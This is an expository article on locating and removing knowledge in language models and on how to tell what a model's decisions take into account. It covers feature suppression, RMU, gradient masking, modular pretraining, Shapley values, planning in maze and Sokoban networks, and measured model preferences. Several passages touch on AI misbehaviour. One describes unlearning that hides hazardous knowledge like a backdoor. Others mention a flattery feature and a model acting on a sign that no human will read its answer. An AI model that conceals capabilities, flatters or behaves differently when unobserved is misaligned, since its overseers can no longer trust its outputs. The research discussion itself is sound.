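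Plain ablation had no effect, and −20 is an unnatural value for this feature. Sparse autoencoder features are never negative in normal use, and this one never rose above 10.88 on the benchmark's text. Suppression also doesn't seem to simply make the model ignorant. A model that knew nothing about bats would fail in about 18 of the 24 orders. With this feature suppressed, the model failed in 19, which is close to guessing, but across other features and questions the number of failures ranged from 2 to 24. A model that fails in all 24 has either acquired a wrong answer or been steered away from the right one.

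Farrell and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the push mattered. Whenever a biology feature fired, they pushed the activations along the direction of a randomly chosen feature instead. In the newer Gemma model, this removed much less knowledge and did more damage elsewhere, so the biology directions themselves mattered. In the older model, random directions worked just as well. The biology features there seem to have signalled when to push, which a feature can do merely by recognising the subject, and almost any large disturbance at that point was enough to spoil the answer.

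The main rival method, Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), changes the model's weights. It trains a few layers to produce scrambled activations on hazardous text and leave activations on other text unchanged. At similar levels of unlearning, suppressing features harmed performance on unrelated multiple-choice questions more than RMU did, but apparently did less harm to the model's general ability to predict web text. After RMU, the older model answered "A" to 62% of the questions, up from 25%. Always answering "A" would score about 25% regardless of the model's knowledge.

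### Suppression that depends on the prompt

Two studies from 2025 reduced the side effects by intervening more selectively. Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, first decide whether a whole prompt is about the unwanted subject. They compute

ρ = (tokens on which at least one selected feature fires) / (all tokens in the prompt).

ρ is the fraction of tokens on which selected features fire, so it is 0.3 if they fire on 12 of 40 tokens. The threshold is the value that 95% of ordinary texts stay below. If ρ is above the threshold, the method sets all the selected features to a large negative value on every token. Otherwise the model runs normally, so a stray biology word in a history question has no effect.

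The researchers tested several methods on the newer Gemma model, using 522 hazardous biology questions and 305 unrelated ones that the model had answered correctly in every order. For each method, they chose the settings that removed the most biological knowledge while keeping at least 99% of the general score.

| Method | Hazardous biology still correct | Unrelated questions still correct |
|---|---|---|
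| Farrell and colleagues' suppression | 59.2% | 99.0% |
| RMU | 50.0% | 99.5% |
| Suppression that depends on the prompt | 29.6% | 99.3% |

The new method brings the score on hazardous questions close to guessing, with almost no measured loss on unrelated questions. But the unrelated questions covered history, geography, computer science and human aging, so they can't show whether the model kept its harmless knowledge of biology. A method that stopped the model from answering any question about kidneys could still do well in this table. The ordinary texts used to select features and set the threshold came from Wikipedia, so some of the chosen features probably respond to biomedical writing in general.

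In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) selected features that fired on hazardous biology papers but almost never on safe ones. One of their methods, which suppressed those features directly, cut a Gemma model's score on the biology questions from 58.6% to 29.9% and its score on general questions from 57.1% to 55.2%. RMU, another unlearning method, cut the biology score to 31.5% without lowering the general score.

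When one of the biology features fired, the study's most aggressive method left it unchanged and instead altered a feature that an automatic labeller had associated with refusing requests. The biology score fell to 27.2%, the lowest of any method tested, and the general score fell to 53.5%. So the model lost nearly all of its measurable knowledge of hazardous biology, although the method hadn't changed any part that was supposed to contain it. In a small trial with adversarial prompts, both this model and the RMU model produced gibberish, which is also not what one would expect from a model that hadn't been trained on the subject.

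Khoriaty and colleagues caution that their comparison may favour their own method on subjects close to biology, because they had trained RMU against Wikipedia instead of safe biology papers. All of these feature methods change activations while the model runs and leave the weights unchanged, so the original knowledge is still there, a limit that Farrell and colleagues acknowledge. The methods may still be useful for a model that people can access only through its developer.

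### A low score is not missing knowledge

Many methods that change the weights seem to do no better, though in principle they could. In a November 2026 study, Shone and Dunlap used the cybersecurity part of WMDP to examine publicly available models that had been through unlearning for cybersecurity. They compared neurons before and after unlearning and concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the hazardous knowledge instead of removing it. Unlearning that carried over to new questions seemed to work like a *backdoor*, a response that stays inactive in a model until a trigger activates it.

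Unlearned models can be tested without access to their neurons by scoring the probability they give to the full text of each answer option, instead of asking for a letter from A to D as the standard test does. By this measure, 14 of the 23 unlearned models still ranked the correct answer first on most of the questions they had got right before unlearning, according to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. Microsoft Research's *AI models told to forget can still be made to remember* (2026) describes a controlled study with a similar outcome, in which standard tests suggested successful forgetting but changed questions did not.

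The study covered cybersecurity, and biology might behave differently. But it exposes a weakness in any argument that certain parts of a model held some knowledge because disabling them changed the answer. Suppose that disabling some features makes a model answer wrongly when asked why ibuprofen is risky at 32 weeks of pregnancy. This could happen for at least three reasons. The features may have held the fact about the fetal kidneys. They may instead have carried the information that the question was about pregnancy, which later layers needed to look up a fact stored elsewhere. Or disabling them may have disrupted all the later computation, as a random push did in the older Gemma model.

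Researchers can test whether disabling parts of a network removed a fact by asking for it in other forms and by asking about neighbouring facts that should survive. If the correct answer still ranks first when the question is put differently, the disabled parts did not hold all of the knowledge. If it doesn't, the knowledge may be gone, or the researchers may not have found the right question yet. Shone and Dunlap found in their companion study that facts are spread over many neurons, so changing only ten or twenty features is less likely to remove a fact completely.

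Researchers would like a copy of the model that had never learned the subject, so they could see what a model without that knowledge looks like. Nobody can make one from a finished model, but a developer who plans ahead can train one by leaving the subject out of the training data.

### Choosing where the knowledge goes

A developer can also decide in advance which weights will learn biology. Training adjusts each weight according to its *gradient*, which measures how much a small increase in that weight would raise the model's prediction error. In its simplest form, the rule is

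new weight = old weight − (step size) × (gradient).

In 2024, Cloud and colleagues proposed *gradient routing*, a way to control which training text each part of a network learns from. When the text concerns a chosen subject, the method sets the gradients outside a designated region to zero, so only the weights in that region change. The developer can delete the region after training.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) introduces a variant called *selective gradient masking*. It assigns some attention heads and MLP neurons in every layer to the unwanted subject and treats each training text according to its label.

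| Label of the text | While the model predicts | While training adjusts the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | All weights take part | Only the assigned weights change |
| Confidently not biology | The assigned weights count as zero | Only the other weights change |
| Uncertain or unlabelled | All weights take part | All weights can change |

The rule for text confidently classified as not biology prepares the rest of the model to work without the assigned weights. After training, the researchers permanently set those weights to zero.

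The earlier form of gradient routing stopped gradients at the activations. This blocks the training signal from reaching earlier parts of the network, so it also disturbs the updates of weights that should have learned normally. Masking the weight gradients instead avoids this. On the biology task described below, the earlier method finished training at about the level ordinary data filtering had reached after 20% of its training.

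### Removing biology from a Wikipedia model

Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 254 million parameters on 3.7 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. Wikipedia's topic classifier labelled 3.7% of the tokens as biology. In each layer, the researchers assigned one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons to biology. They treated a random tenth of the other text as definitely not biology and the rest as unlabelled.

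They compared the result with two models trained on filtered data. The weak filter removed the biology articles, and the strict filter also removed articles on medicine and health, chemistry, and earth and environment, which often contain some biology. The table shows how much of an ordinary model's training computation would have been enough for equally good predictions.

| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry and environment | General knowledge |
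|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 4–5% | 93% | 110% |
| Strict filter | 4–5% | 33% | 115% |
| Selective gradient masking | 1% | 62% | 95% |

The filtered models exceed 100% on general knowledge because the computation that would have gone to biology went to other articles. Masking removed the most biology, but it reduced general knowledge by as much as training with about 5% less computation would (the paper gives 6% in places). The loss was larger in neighbouring subjects, where the masked model did much worse than the weakly filtered one.

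That neighbouring column matters a great deal for claim A. Some loss is unavoidable, since biology helps people predict medical text too. But the classifier gave each article a single topic. An article about the ductus arteriosus could fall under medicine or biology, and its label would determine whether the model had to learn about this blood vessel in the assigned weights. The experiment therefore confines what Wikipedia's classifier labels as biology, which overlaps only partly with human biology as a doctor would define it.

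Shilov and colleagues checked two ways the biology figure could mislead. After the deletion, a model might give all biology words very low probabilities, which would look like ignorance but be easy to correct, so they trained a correction to the output scores before measuring. They also confirmed that the errors were spread broadly over the words of biology articles rather than coming from a few extreme failures.

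The third check measured how quickly the models could relearn biology from new text. A model that still contains the knowledge but doesn't show it should need much less text than one that never had it. The model treated with RMU returned to the level of an ordinary model after 13 million tokens of biology text. The masked and strictly filtered models needed 92 million, and the weakly filtered one 85 million. Part of the masked model's slower relearning may have come from its slightly lower general ability. In the later stages of relearning, it behaved like a weakly filtered model of equal general ability. Even so, slow relearning is much better evidence that the knowledge is absent than a low exam score is.

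### When the labels are wrong

With filtering, the model still learns from every biology article the classifier misses. Masking can handle these missed articles better because of an effect that Cloud and colleagues called *absorption*. Once the assigned weights have learned a subject from labelled text, the model also uses mainly those weights to process unlabelled text about it, so training on that text mostly changes them.

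To measure this, Shilov and colleagues used children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the subject to remove. With no masking or filtering at fault, they knew the true label of every story and could withhold as many labels as they liked. In one run, a model with 64 million parameters read 144 million tokens of Spanish without labels. After the researchers deleted the assigned weights, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had read only 965,000 tokens of it:

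leakage = 965,000 / 144,000,000 ≈ 0.7%.

A filter that had missed the same stories would have a leakage of 100% by definition. In models of this size, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% when up to 40% of the Spanish text was unlabelled. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. Spanish is an easier case than human biology, though, because its vocabulary rarely appears in English text, while kidneys come up in recipes, crime reports and biographies.

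### What stays outside the assigned weights

Masking kept biology out of most of the Wikipedia model, but the remaining 64 neurons and one head per layer never learned much of it. Even before the deletion, the model did only as well at biology as an ordinary model trained with 15% of the computation. The deletion reduced this figure to 1%.

A looser version gave biology 256 neurons per layer and let biology text also change the table of word vectors and the lists that neurons write to the stream. This model reached the equivalent of 70% of ordinary training on biology before deletion and 12% afterwards, so the assigned weights clearly contributed a lot to a real competence. But more biology also remained after deletion, because the text could change weights that the researchers didn't delete.

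The choice between these versions shows how hard it is to make a part both sufficient and exclusive. Biology text depends on grammar, arithmetic, chemistry and ordinary words, and the assigned weights only have to add what the rest of the network can't supply. Even with full masking, they work on activations from the rest of the network, so on their own they would hold no knowledge of kidneys.

A successor to this method gives each subject its own removable module. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, add small extra MLPs to each layer, so that its output is

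h_out = E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in).

E₁ is the main MLP, the other terms are the modules, and each m is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off. In a model with 800 million parameters, the modules covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, so one training run gives 16 possible combinations of active modules. Each module always learned from text on its own subject. The rest of the network also learned from that text, but only with a probability of 50% on each batch, so the virology module was not meant to hold everything the model learned about viruses.

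With a module off, the model performed about as well on that subject as a filtered model, meaning one trained without the subject's texts, and it was about as resistant to relearning. In tests of one subject at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, the difference between having and lacking the subject grew with size. A filtered model is a much better standard for comparison than zero knowledge, because a model can learn part of almost any subject from other texts. Roland and colleagues found an extreme case in a set of children's stories. A small model never trained on stories about deadlines still predicted them as well as an ordinary model trained with 65% of the computation. With its deadline module off, the modular model did as well as an ordinary model trained with 61%.

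Developers of such a model can identify the components that represent virology better than anyone can for an ordinary model, because they know what text shaped the virology module and can measure what the model loses without it. However, they measured success by how well the model predicts text, not by what it can do. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* adds that none of the company's production models use the method and that some knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate. The method also does not help to locate biology in a model already trained in the usual way.

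### Models of DNA and proteins

Models trained on DNA or amino acid sequences instead of words have a different advantage, because laboratories have spent decades recording what particular stretches of those sequences do. Researchers can compare where a feature fires with where a database places a gene, a binding site or a fold.

Evo 2 is a model trained on DNA from all domains of life. *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (Brixi et al., 2025) used a sparse autoencoder to look for known biology in the model. Some features matched the boundaries between exons, which cells keep when they process a gene's RNA, and introns, which they cut out. Another feature fired on prophages, which are viral DNA lodged in bacterial genomes, and on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of viral DNA that bacteria keep as a record of past infections. Annotations of the DNA showed that "prophage"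 was too narrow a label for this feature.

In *InterPLM* (2024), Simon and Zou compared features learned from the protein language model ESM-2 with annotations in Swiss-Prot, a database manually curated by experts. In a single layer, up to 2,548 features matched known concepts, covering up to 143 concepts, while at most 46 neurons had a clear match, covering 15. This favours learned features over neurons in ESM-2, though not necessarily in current language models. One feature for a known motif also fired on a protein whose Swiss-Prot entry didn't list that motif, and another database confirmed that the protein had it.

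Researchers can sometimes check what a model relies on against patients' diagnoses. In January 2026, the companies Goodfire and Prima Mente reported on a model that reads DNA fragments from blood samples and predicts Alzheimer's disease. They found that it relied heavily on the lengths of the fragments. Laboratories can measure those lengths without the model, so other researchers can check whether they differ between patients and healthy people, and whether the difference holds in a new group of patients.

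An outside standard of this kind removes much of the guesswork from labelling. Neither the researcher nor another language model has to decide what the examples that most strongly activate a feature have in common, and precision and recall can be calculated for each annotated category. But the databases have gaps, so a feature that matches nothing in them could be an artefact or biology that nobody has described yet. A match is evidence that the network represents the information, but it doesn't show that the network uses it.

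A language model's knowledge of physiology has no comparable reference map. Medicine has excellent textbooks and anatomical catalogues, but they describe the body, not the sentences a model processes. A protein database can mark amino acids 40 to 60 as a binding site, but no database specifies at which word in a pregnant woman's question about ibuprofen a model should start representing the fetal kidneys, or whether it should do so before identifying ibuprofen as an NSAID.

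Researchers can build small pieces of such a map, such as a doctor-checked list of drugs, the organs they harm, and the weeks of pregnancy in which the harm occurs. That would give a definite standard for one small part of physiology, though researchers would still have to decide how each fact should show up in text.

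## What it means for a decision to take something into account

Claim B is about why the model advised against ibuprofen. It says that the risk to the fetus was a *consideration*, meaning that it made a difference to the decision, counted for or against an option, and had some weight compared with other influences. If z is again the output score for "avoid" minus the score for "fine", the simplest version is

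z = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Each x measures how strongly one consideration is present. The sign of its w shows which answer the consideration favours, the size of w shows how much it counts, and b is the model's leaning when none are present. Real models may not simply add considerations up, but anyone who makes claim B should be able to say what x is and give at least the sign and rough size of its effect.

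### From a topic to an aim

"The model took the risk to the fetus into account" can mean at least five things. In this table, each claim is stronger than the one above it.

| Claim about the ibuprofen answer | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The model represents the risk | A probe reads the risk from the activations and passes the controls for shortcuts |
| The representation affects the answer | Patching in the state from a question about a safe drug changes z |
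| It does so through its meaning | The effect survives rewording and disappears when the risk does |
| It counts against saying yes | A greater risk raises z and a smaller one lowers it |
| The model aims to avoid the harm | It favours whatever avoids the harm, even where the usual medical advice does not |

A researcher can separate meaning from wording by changing one and keeping the other. "My baby is due in eight weeks" means the same as "I am 32 weeks pregnant" but uses different words. "My sister is 32 weeks pregnant, can I take ibuprofen for my knee?" keeps the words "32 weeks pregnant", but the person taking the drug is not the one who is pregnant. A model that still warns the user about amniotic fluid has reacted to those words and not to who is pregnant.

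The layout of a question can greatly change a language model's answer. *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025) gave language models survey questions about values and changed only the layout, for example by reversing the order of the options or asking for a number instead of the option's text. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers often shifted by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries.

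The sign needs a separate test because a representation can affect the answer in opposite directions. For example, a feature for fetal risk might trigger both a warning and a reassuring tone, and only the change in z shows which has the larger effect on the answer.

It is harder to tell an aim from a fact that the model uses. Suppose one model aims to protect the fetus and another aims to give the answer a pharmacist would approve of. Both advise against ibuprofen at 32 weeks, and in both the risk to the fetus raises z. But the second model uses the risk only as evidence of what the pharmacist would approve of. To tell the models apart, a researcher could tell each one that trials have shown a new drug to harm the fetal kidneys, but that pharmacists haven't heard of the trials and still recommend it.

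### Believing, wanting and merely mentioning

Philosophers would describe the difference between these two models in terms of *propositional attitudes*. A proposition is something that can be true or false, such as "ibuprofen can harm the fetal kidneys at 32 weeks". An attitude is a stance towards a proposition, such as believing it, wanting it to be true, or supposing it for the sake of argument. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers need to find attitudes because concepts alone don't explain what a system does. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are both active, the system could be representing an instruction to kill humans or a prohibition on killing them. Even when the proposition is clear, believing that a war has started is very different from having a war as a goal.

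Features for "NSAID", "fetus" and "kidney damage" could all be active when a model judges that ibuprofen is dangerous, when it repeats a friend's mistaken opinion, or when it works through a hypothetical case, so the features' labels would not be enough to distinguish these situations.

Chalmers proposes *thought logging* as a long-term goal. A thought log would list a system's important attitudes over time. For a chess program, it might record the goal of winning, a judgment with probability 0.8 that a certain queen move will win, the new goal of making that move, and the move itself. *Reason logging* would add links from each attitude to the later ones it helped produce. A reliable reason log of the ibuprofen answer would establish claim B.

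Current tools are better at finding beliefs than wants. Researchers can train a probe on the positions in a board game because they know which square each piece is on, but nobody has a list of a language model's true goals to use as training labels. Sparse autoencoders don't need such a list, but they mostly find concepts. Chalmers discusses a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that is active when the model flatters people. A model can flatter without having flattery as a goal, or even having the concept. Feng and colleagues made some progress on propositions by building probes that find names and countries, then detect which ones the model has bound together, as in "Greg lives in Italy". But this work used simple, artificial worlds and covered only attitudes that resemble belief.

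One common principle is that a system wants something if, roughly, it acts in ways that would bring that thing about if its beliefs were true. A researcher therefore can't work out what a system wants without knowing what it believes. A model that recommends ibuprofen at 32 weeks of pregnancy may give no weight to the fetus, or it may give the fetus great weight but be wrong about the drug. Telling the model the facts and asking again would help to separate these explanations.

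Many people doubt that AI systems have beliefs or wants. Chalmers replies that researchers can define more general attitudes that don't require a mind. His example is a thermostat, which represents the current temperature and has a target temperature. The two are easy to tell apart by intervention, because raising the reading turns the heating off and raising the target turns it on. In a language model, nobody has labelled the reading and the target, and there may be no separate part for each.

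### When two reasons are each enough

Suppose the model advises against ibuprofen if either of two representations is active, one of harm to the fetus and one of general legal caution. Both are active when the woman asks her question. The answer changes only if a researcher ablates both, as with the two attention heads that each delivered a sufficient warning. The answer is *overdetermined*, and a researcher who ablated one representation at a time would measure zero effect for each.

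The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members, avoids this result. It starts with every consideration switched off, switches them on one at a time in every possible order, and averages the change that each one makes. For n considerations, the value of consideration i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

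where the sum runs over every set S of considerations that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of considerations in S. Here v(S) is 1 if the model advises against ibuprofen with only the considerations in S switched on, and 0 otherwise.

The harm and the legal caution can be switched on in two orders in this example. Switching on the harm changes the answer if it comes first and changes nothing if it comes second, so the harm's value is (1 + 0) / 2 = ½. The legal caution's value is also ½.

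The Shapley values add up to the whole effect, but they don't show how the considerations combine. A model that advised against the drug only when both were present would have the same values.

| How the model combines them | Effect of removing the harm | Effect of removing the caution | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | ½ |
| Both are needed | 1 | 1 | ½ |

A developer who planned to train away the excessive legal caution would need to know which of these models they had, because the woman would still get the right advice in only one of them. Reporting the answer for every combination of considerations is therefore more informative than reporting a single number for each consideration, though 20 considerations have more than a million combinations.

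The Shapley value also depends on how the researcher divides up the considerations. If harm to the fetus's kidneys and harm to its heart count separately, and either of them or the caution is enough on its own, each of the three gets ⅓. The two kinds of harm then total ⅔ instead of ½, although the model hasn't changed. The value depends on how the researcher switches a consideration off, too, as the result of any ablation does. The formula would still split the credit equally if the caution had settled the answer before the model processed the harm.

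Sometimes measuring the score instead of the answer makes the problem easier. Suppose that

z = −2 + 3 × harm + 3 × caution,

where each consideration is 1 when active and 0 when not. With both active, z is 4. Removing either lowers it to 1, so the answer is still "avoid", but the drop reveals that the consideration contributed. If the model instead used −2 + 6 × (the larger of the two), removing either would leave z at 4, and only removing both would reveal anything. An explanation in terms of reasons therefore has to cover groups of components as well as single ones, which is among the requirements that Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) set out in *Explaining neural networks with reasons*.

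### Considerations that seldom matter

Other considerations go undetected because they are inactive during the tests. The model might normally recommend paracetamol in pregnancy but advise against it for a woman with severe liver disease. If nobody in the test questions has liver disease, ablating the component that detects it will probably not change the model's recommendations. If such a case comes up once in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including one.

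Chalmers distinguishes *occurrent* attitudes, which are active at the moment, from *dispositional* ones, which are usually inactive. A network would encode occurrent attitudes in its activations and dispositional ones, such as giving weight to liver disease, in its weights.

Researchers can find this disposition by adding liver disease to the prompt, because doctors already know that liver disease matters. They wouldn't know to test for considerations that nobody expects, such as a sign in the prompt that no human will read the answer. To find those, they would have to either test for them by luck or have a way to read dispositions from the weights.

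### Is there a decision process to point to?

It would help if a model had one identifiable place where it compared options against a goal. Researchers could then read the goal directly and would depend less on guessing which situations to test. John Wentworth, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*, proposes using such a place to make AI systems pursue the aims that people intend. The proposal has three steps:

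- Find the system's internal concept for the intended aim, such as what the user wants.
- Find the internal search process that looks for ways to achieve a goal.
- Rewire the search so that this concept becomes its goal.

If an AI medical assistant searched for the reply most likely to please a pregnant patient, someone with good enough tools could redirect the search towards the reply that best protects her and the fetus.

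The proposal assumes that the system contains a search whose goal can be replaced. It also assumes the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, which *Alignment targets and the natural abstraction hypothesis* describes as the view that many different kinds of mind will learn roughly the same high-level concepts. If the hypothesis is false, the model may have no concept that matches the aim its developers intended. Wentworth also acknowledges that someone would still have to choose the right aim, and wouldn't trust the method with a superintelligence, where a slightly wrong aim could be disastrous.

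The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubts that the systems that matter will contain such a search. In the comments on the proposal, Shah describes the opposite view as a very specific claim about how intelligence works, with little evidence behind it. Searching also takes more computation than using *heuristics*, which are learned shortcuts, and training favours efficiency. A model might compare ten plans, or even a million, but its decision would depend mostly on which plans it generated. If a medical assistant only ever generated pleasing replies, giving it a new rule for choosing among them would not help much.

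Another commenter gives the example of Stockfish, a chess engine that combines search with specialised knowledge of which positions tend to win. Someone could change its goal to having as many pawns as possible, but most of that knowledge would then be useless.

Wentworth replies that some heuristics depend on the environment and not on the goal. In a maze, the straight-line distance to a target is a useful guide wherever the target is, and a program can derive it by ignoring the walls. People also pursue whatever goals their jobs require, such as finding housing for guests at short notice or shipping books by Christmas, so Wentworth thinks they must have a search whose goal can change. A search can also call itself to solve smaller problems, in which case only the outermost goal would need replacing. Shah accepts that a system could work this way but expects real ones to rely much more on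 knowledge specific to their training.

Current language models often reason at length before they answer, and a user can change what the models work towards by changing the prompt. Shah regards this as different from having an explicit internal goal that someone could find and replace. A model that follows the instruction "find me a safe painkiller" can take on a goal from its prompt, but this doesn't show whether it also has a lasting goal of its own, or where in the network that goal would be.

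Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI systems safe, is more sympathetic to redirecting a search but points out that a system's own intentions may be especially hard to isolate. To find a component for kidneys, researchers can show the model texts about kidneys and record what becomes active. Showing it a story about someone who intends to deceive a patient would activate its concept of deception, but the model might have no such intention. Researchers would need to record its activity in situations where they already knew what it intended.

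Byrnes also argues that the brain stores beliefs and desires in different parts and updates them in different ways. In Byrnes's simplified picture, the desire part gives a positive or negative score to a thought or plan from the belief part. In a system built like this, researchers would have an obvious place to look for the signs and weights in claim B. Language models have no such separation, because the same training process adjusts all their weights to improve the same outputs. Gradient routing, which researchers have used to confine biology to chosen weights, might in principle confine desires too, but nobody knows whether a model can keep beliefs and desires separate without losing ability.

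### A goal inside a maze-solving network

In smaller networks, researchers can check whether training produces goals that they can locate. Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network with 3.5 million parameters that had learned to reach a piece of cheese in a maze. During training the cheese was always near the top right corner, so going to the cheese and going to the top right required almost the same moves. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, which tests on mazes like those in training could not have revealed.

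In about 5,000 mazes where the two goals required different moves, three distances predicted the network's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". One of these was the straight-line distance from the point of decision to the cheese, which mattered even when the researchers controlled for the number of steps. The network therefore seems to have taken into account how close the cheese was in a straight line, even though the route to nearby cheese can be long.

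The network has 128 channels about halfway through, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations. In 11 of them, the strongest activations followed the position of the cheese. The researchers replaced the activations in these channels with those from other mazes. When the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, the most likely move at the decision point changed in 40% of 200 mazes. When it was in the same place, the move changed in 11%. The channels therefore affected behaviour mainly, but not only, through the location of the cheese.

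The researchers could also redirect the network by setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, which often sent it towards the corresponding part of the maze. They measured how well this worked by taking the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves on the direct path to the target. In 13 by 13 mazes, the result was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the real cheese worked better, so the network must also have tracked the cheese in ways they hadn't found.

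This is probably the closest existing demonstration of the last row in the table, because the edit made the network head for the edited location. But the edit sometimes had no effect, just as the network sometimes didn't go to the cheese, and it was harder to steer the network to squares far from the route to the top right. The network also resembles the overdetermined ibuprofen answer, since several redundant channels carry the same goal. Finding where a network stores a target also does not show that it searches for a route there.

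### Plans inside a Sokoban network

The box-pushing game Sokoban provides better evidence of search. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in an 8-by-8 grid, and a careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) examined a network built without a planning procedure or a model of how the game works. They counted it as planning if it formed sequences of possible future actions, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and let the results influence what it did.

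Linear probes were trained to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did much better on the network's internal state than on the raw picture of the board, so the network had computed much of this information itself. Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected paths from boxes to targets.

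These paths changed as the network computed. In one example, the network began with a route that couldn't work and replaced it with a longer one. It extended paths forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often several at once. Bush and colleagues also steered the network by altering the represented plan, so the plan influenced its moves.

*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that a similar network contained a plan that predicted its moves about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a level, which gave it more time to compute. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes part of the mechanism. Some channels represent pushes in a particular direction, and a high activation at a square means that a box there will move that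 way. The weights connecting these channels encode how each push changes a box's position, and so extend a path one square at a time. They can also carry negative values back along a path, which erases its last few steps and lets another path replace it.

Training can therefore produce something much like a search, even in a network that nobody designed to search. This answers part of Shah's doubt, but Wentworth's proposal needs a much more flexible search. This one uses rules about pushing boxes in four directions. The studies changed the network's plans but not its overall goal, and it isn't clear that the same machinery could work for any goal except getting boxes onto targets.

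The evidence for language models is weaker. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) used probes on a language model that was moving through a grid towards a goal. The activations contained a rough map of where the model and the goal were, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with it. After the model had reasoned in writing, its activations contained less about the map and more about the next move. According to the study, researchers have no established method for reliably attributing goals to such systems. The goal in this experiment came from the task, so finding its location on the map doesn't reveal what the model would pursue without instructions.

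### Measuring what a model prefers

Another approach is to infer a language model's values from many choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, described 500 possible states of the world to 23 models and repeatedly asked which of two they preferred. The models had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers swapped the order of the options to cancel out any preference for a letter, then gave every outcome an average utility μ and a variance σ², chosen to fit

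P(x preferred to y) = Φ( (μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²) ).

Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal distribution. If x has an average utility of 1 and y has an average utility of 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

Larger models fitted this formula better. In the largest, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Linear probes could predict the utilities from the models' activations. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time.

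These utilities look like the weights that claim B needs. Mazeika and colleagues even calculated exchange rates between human lives by fitting the utility of saving N people from a country as

U(N) = a ln(N) + b.

If two countries had a = 1 and their values of b differed by 2.3, one life in the first would be worth ten in the second, because ln(10) is about 2.3. The researchers estimated that GPT-4o valued one life in Japan roughly as much as ten in the United States.

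But the models could not answer that they valued both options equally. When *Randomness, Not Representation* added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it for every pair of countries. *Mind the Gap* (2026) tested 24 models on other choices and let them answer that they had no preference or that it depended. Between 48% and 100% of their stated preferences then became neutral. The forced choices may still be meaningful, since training may have taught the models that neutrality is the acceptable answer. A forced choice could reveal a slight leaning that the model would otherwise override, but that leaning would be a poor guide to decisions in which the model can override it.

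Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, tested more directly whether a consideration counts for or against an outcome. They wrote seven versions of each outcome, in which the feature that made it good or bad became steadily stronger or weaker, and kept the 100 sets that passed checks by another model. They had models choose between each version and 30 fixed alternatives. A model with coherent values should never choose a version less often as it becomes more desirable. The table shows how often this held across all seven versions.

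| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

The test is strict, because a single dip from 50% to 48% counts as a failure. Seven different values in random order would pass only once in 5,040 tries, so the models were far from choosing at random. But a model that ignored the change would also pass, since its choices would never fall. The failures still matter for claim B, because if strengthening a reason sometimes makes a model less likely to act on it, one weight can't describe how the model uses that reason. Reasoning helped all three models, but the largest was less consistent than the mid-sized one.

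A consistent ranking may also have little effect on what a model does. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, first measured the preferences of seven models. The fitted utilities predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, technical incident reports, and translations for a supposed competition. The researchers told each model that if its work won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked either high or low. Other models judged the pairs of texts without seeing these promises.

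| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first text won |
|---|---|
| A preferred outcome or a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| A plea for effort or none | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome or no outcome | 40.5% |

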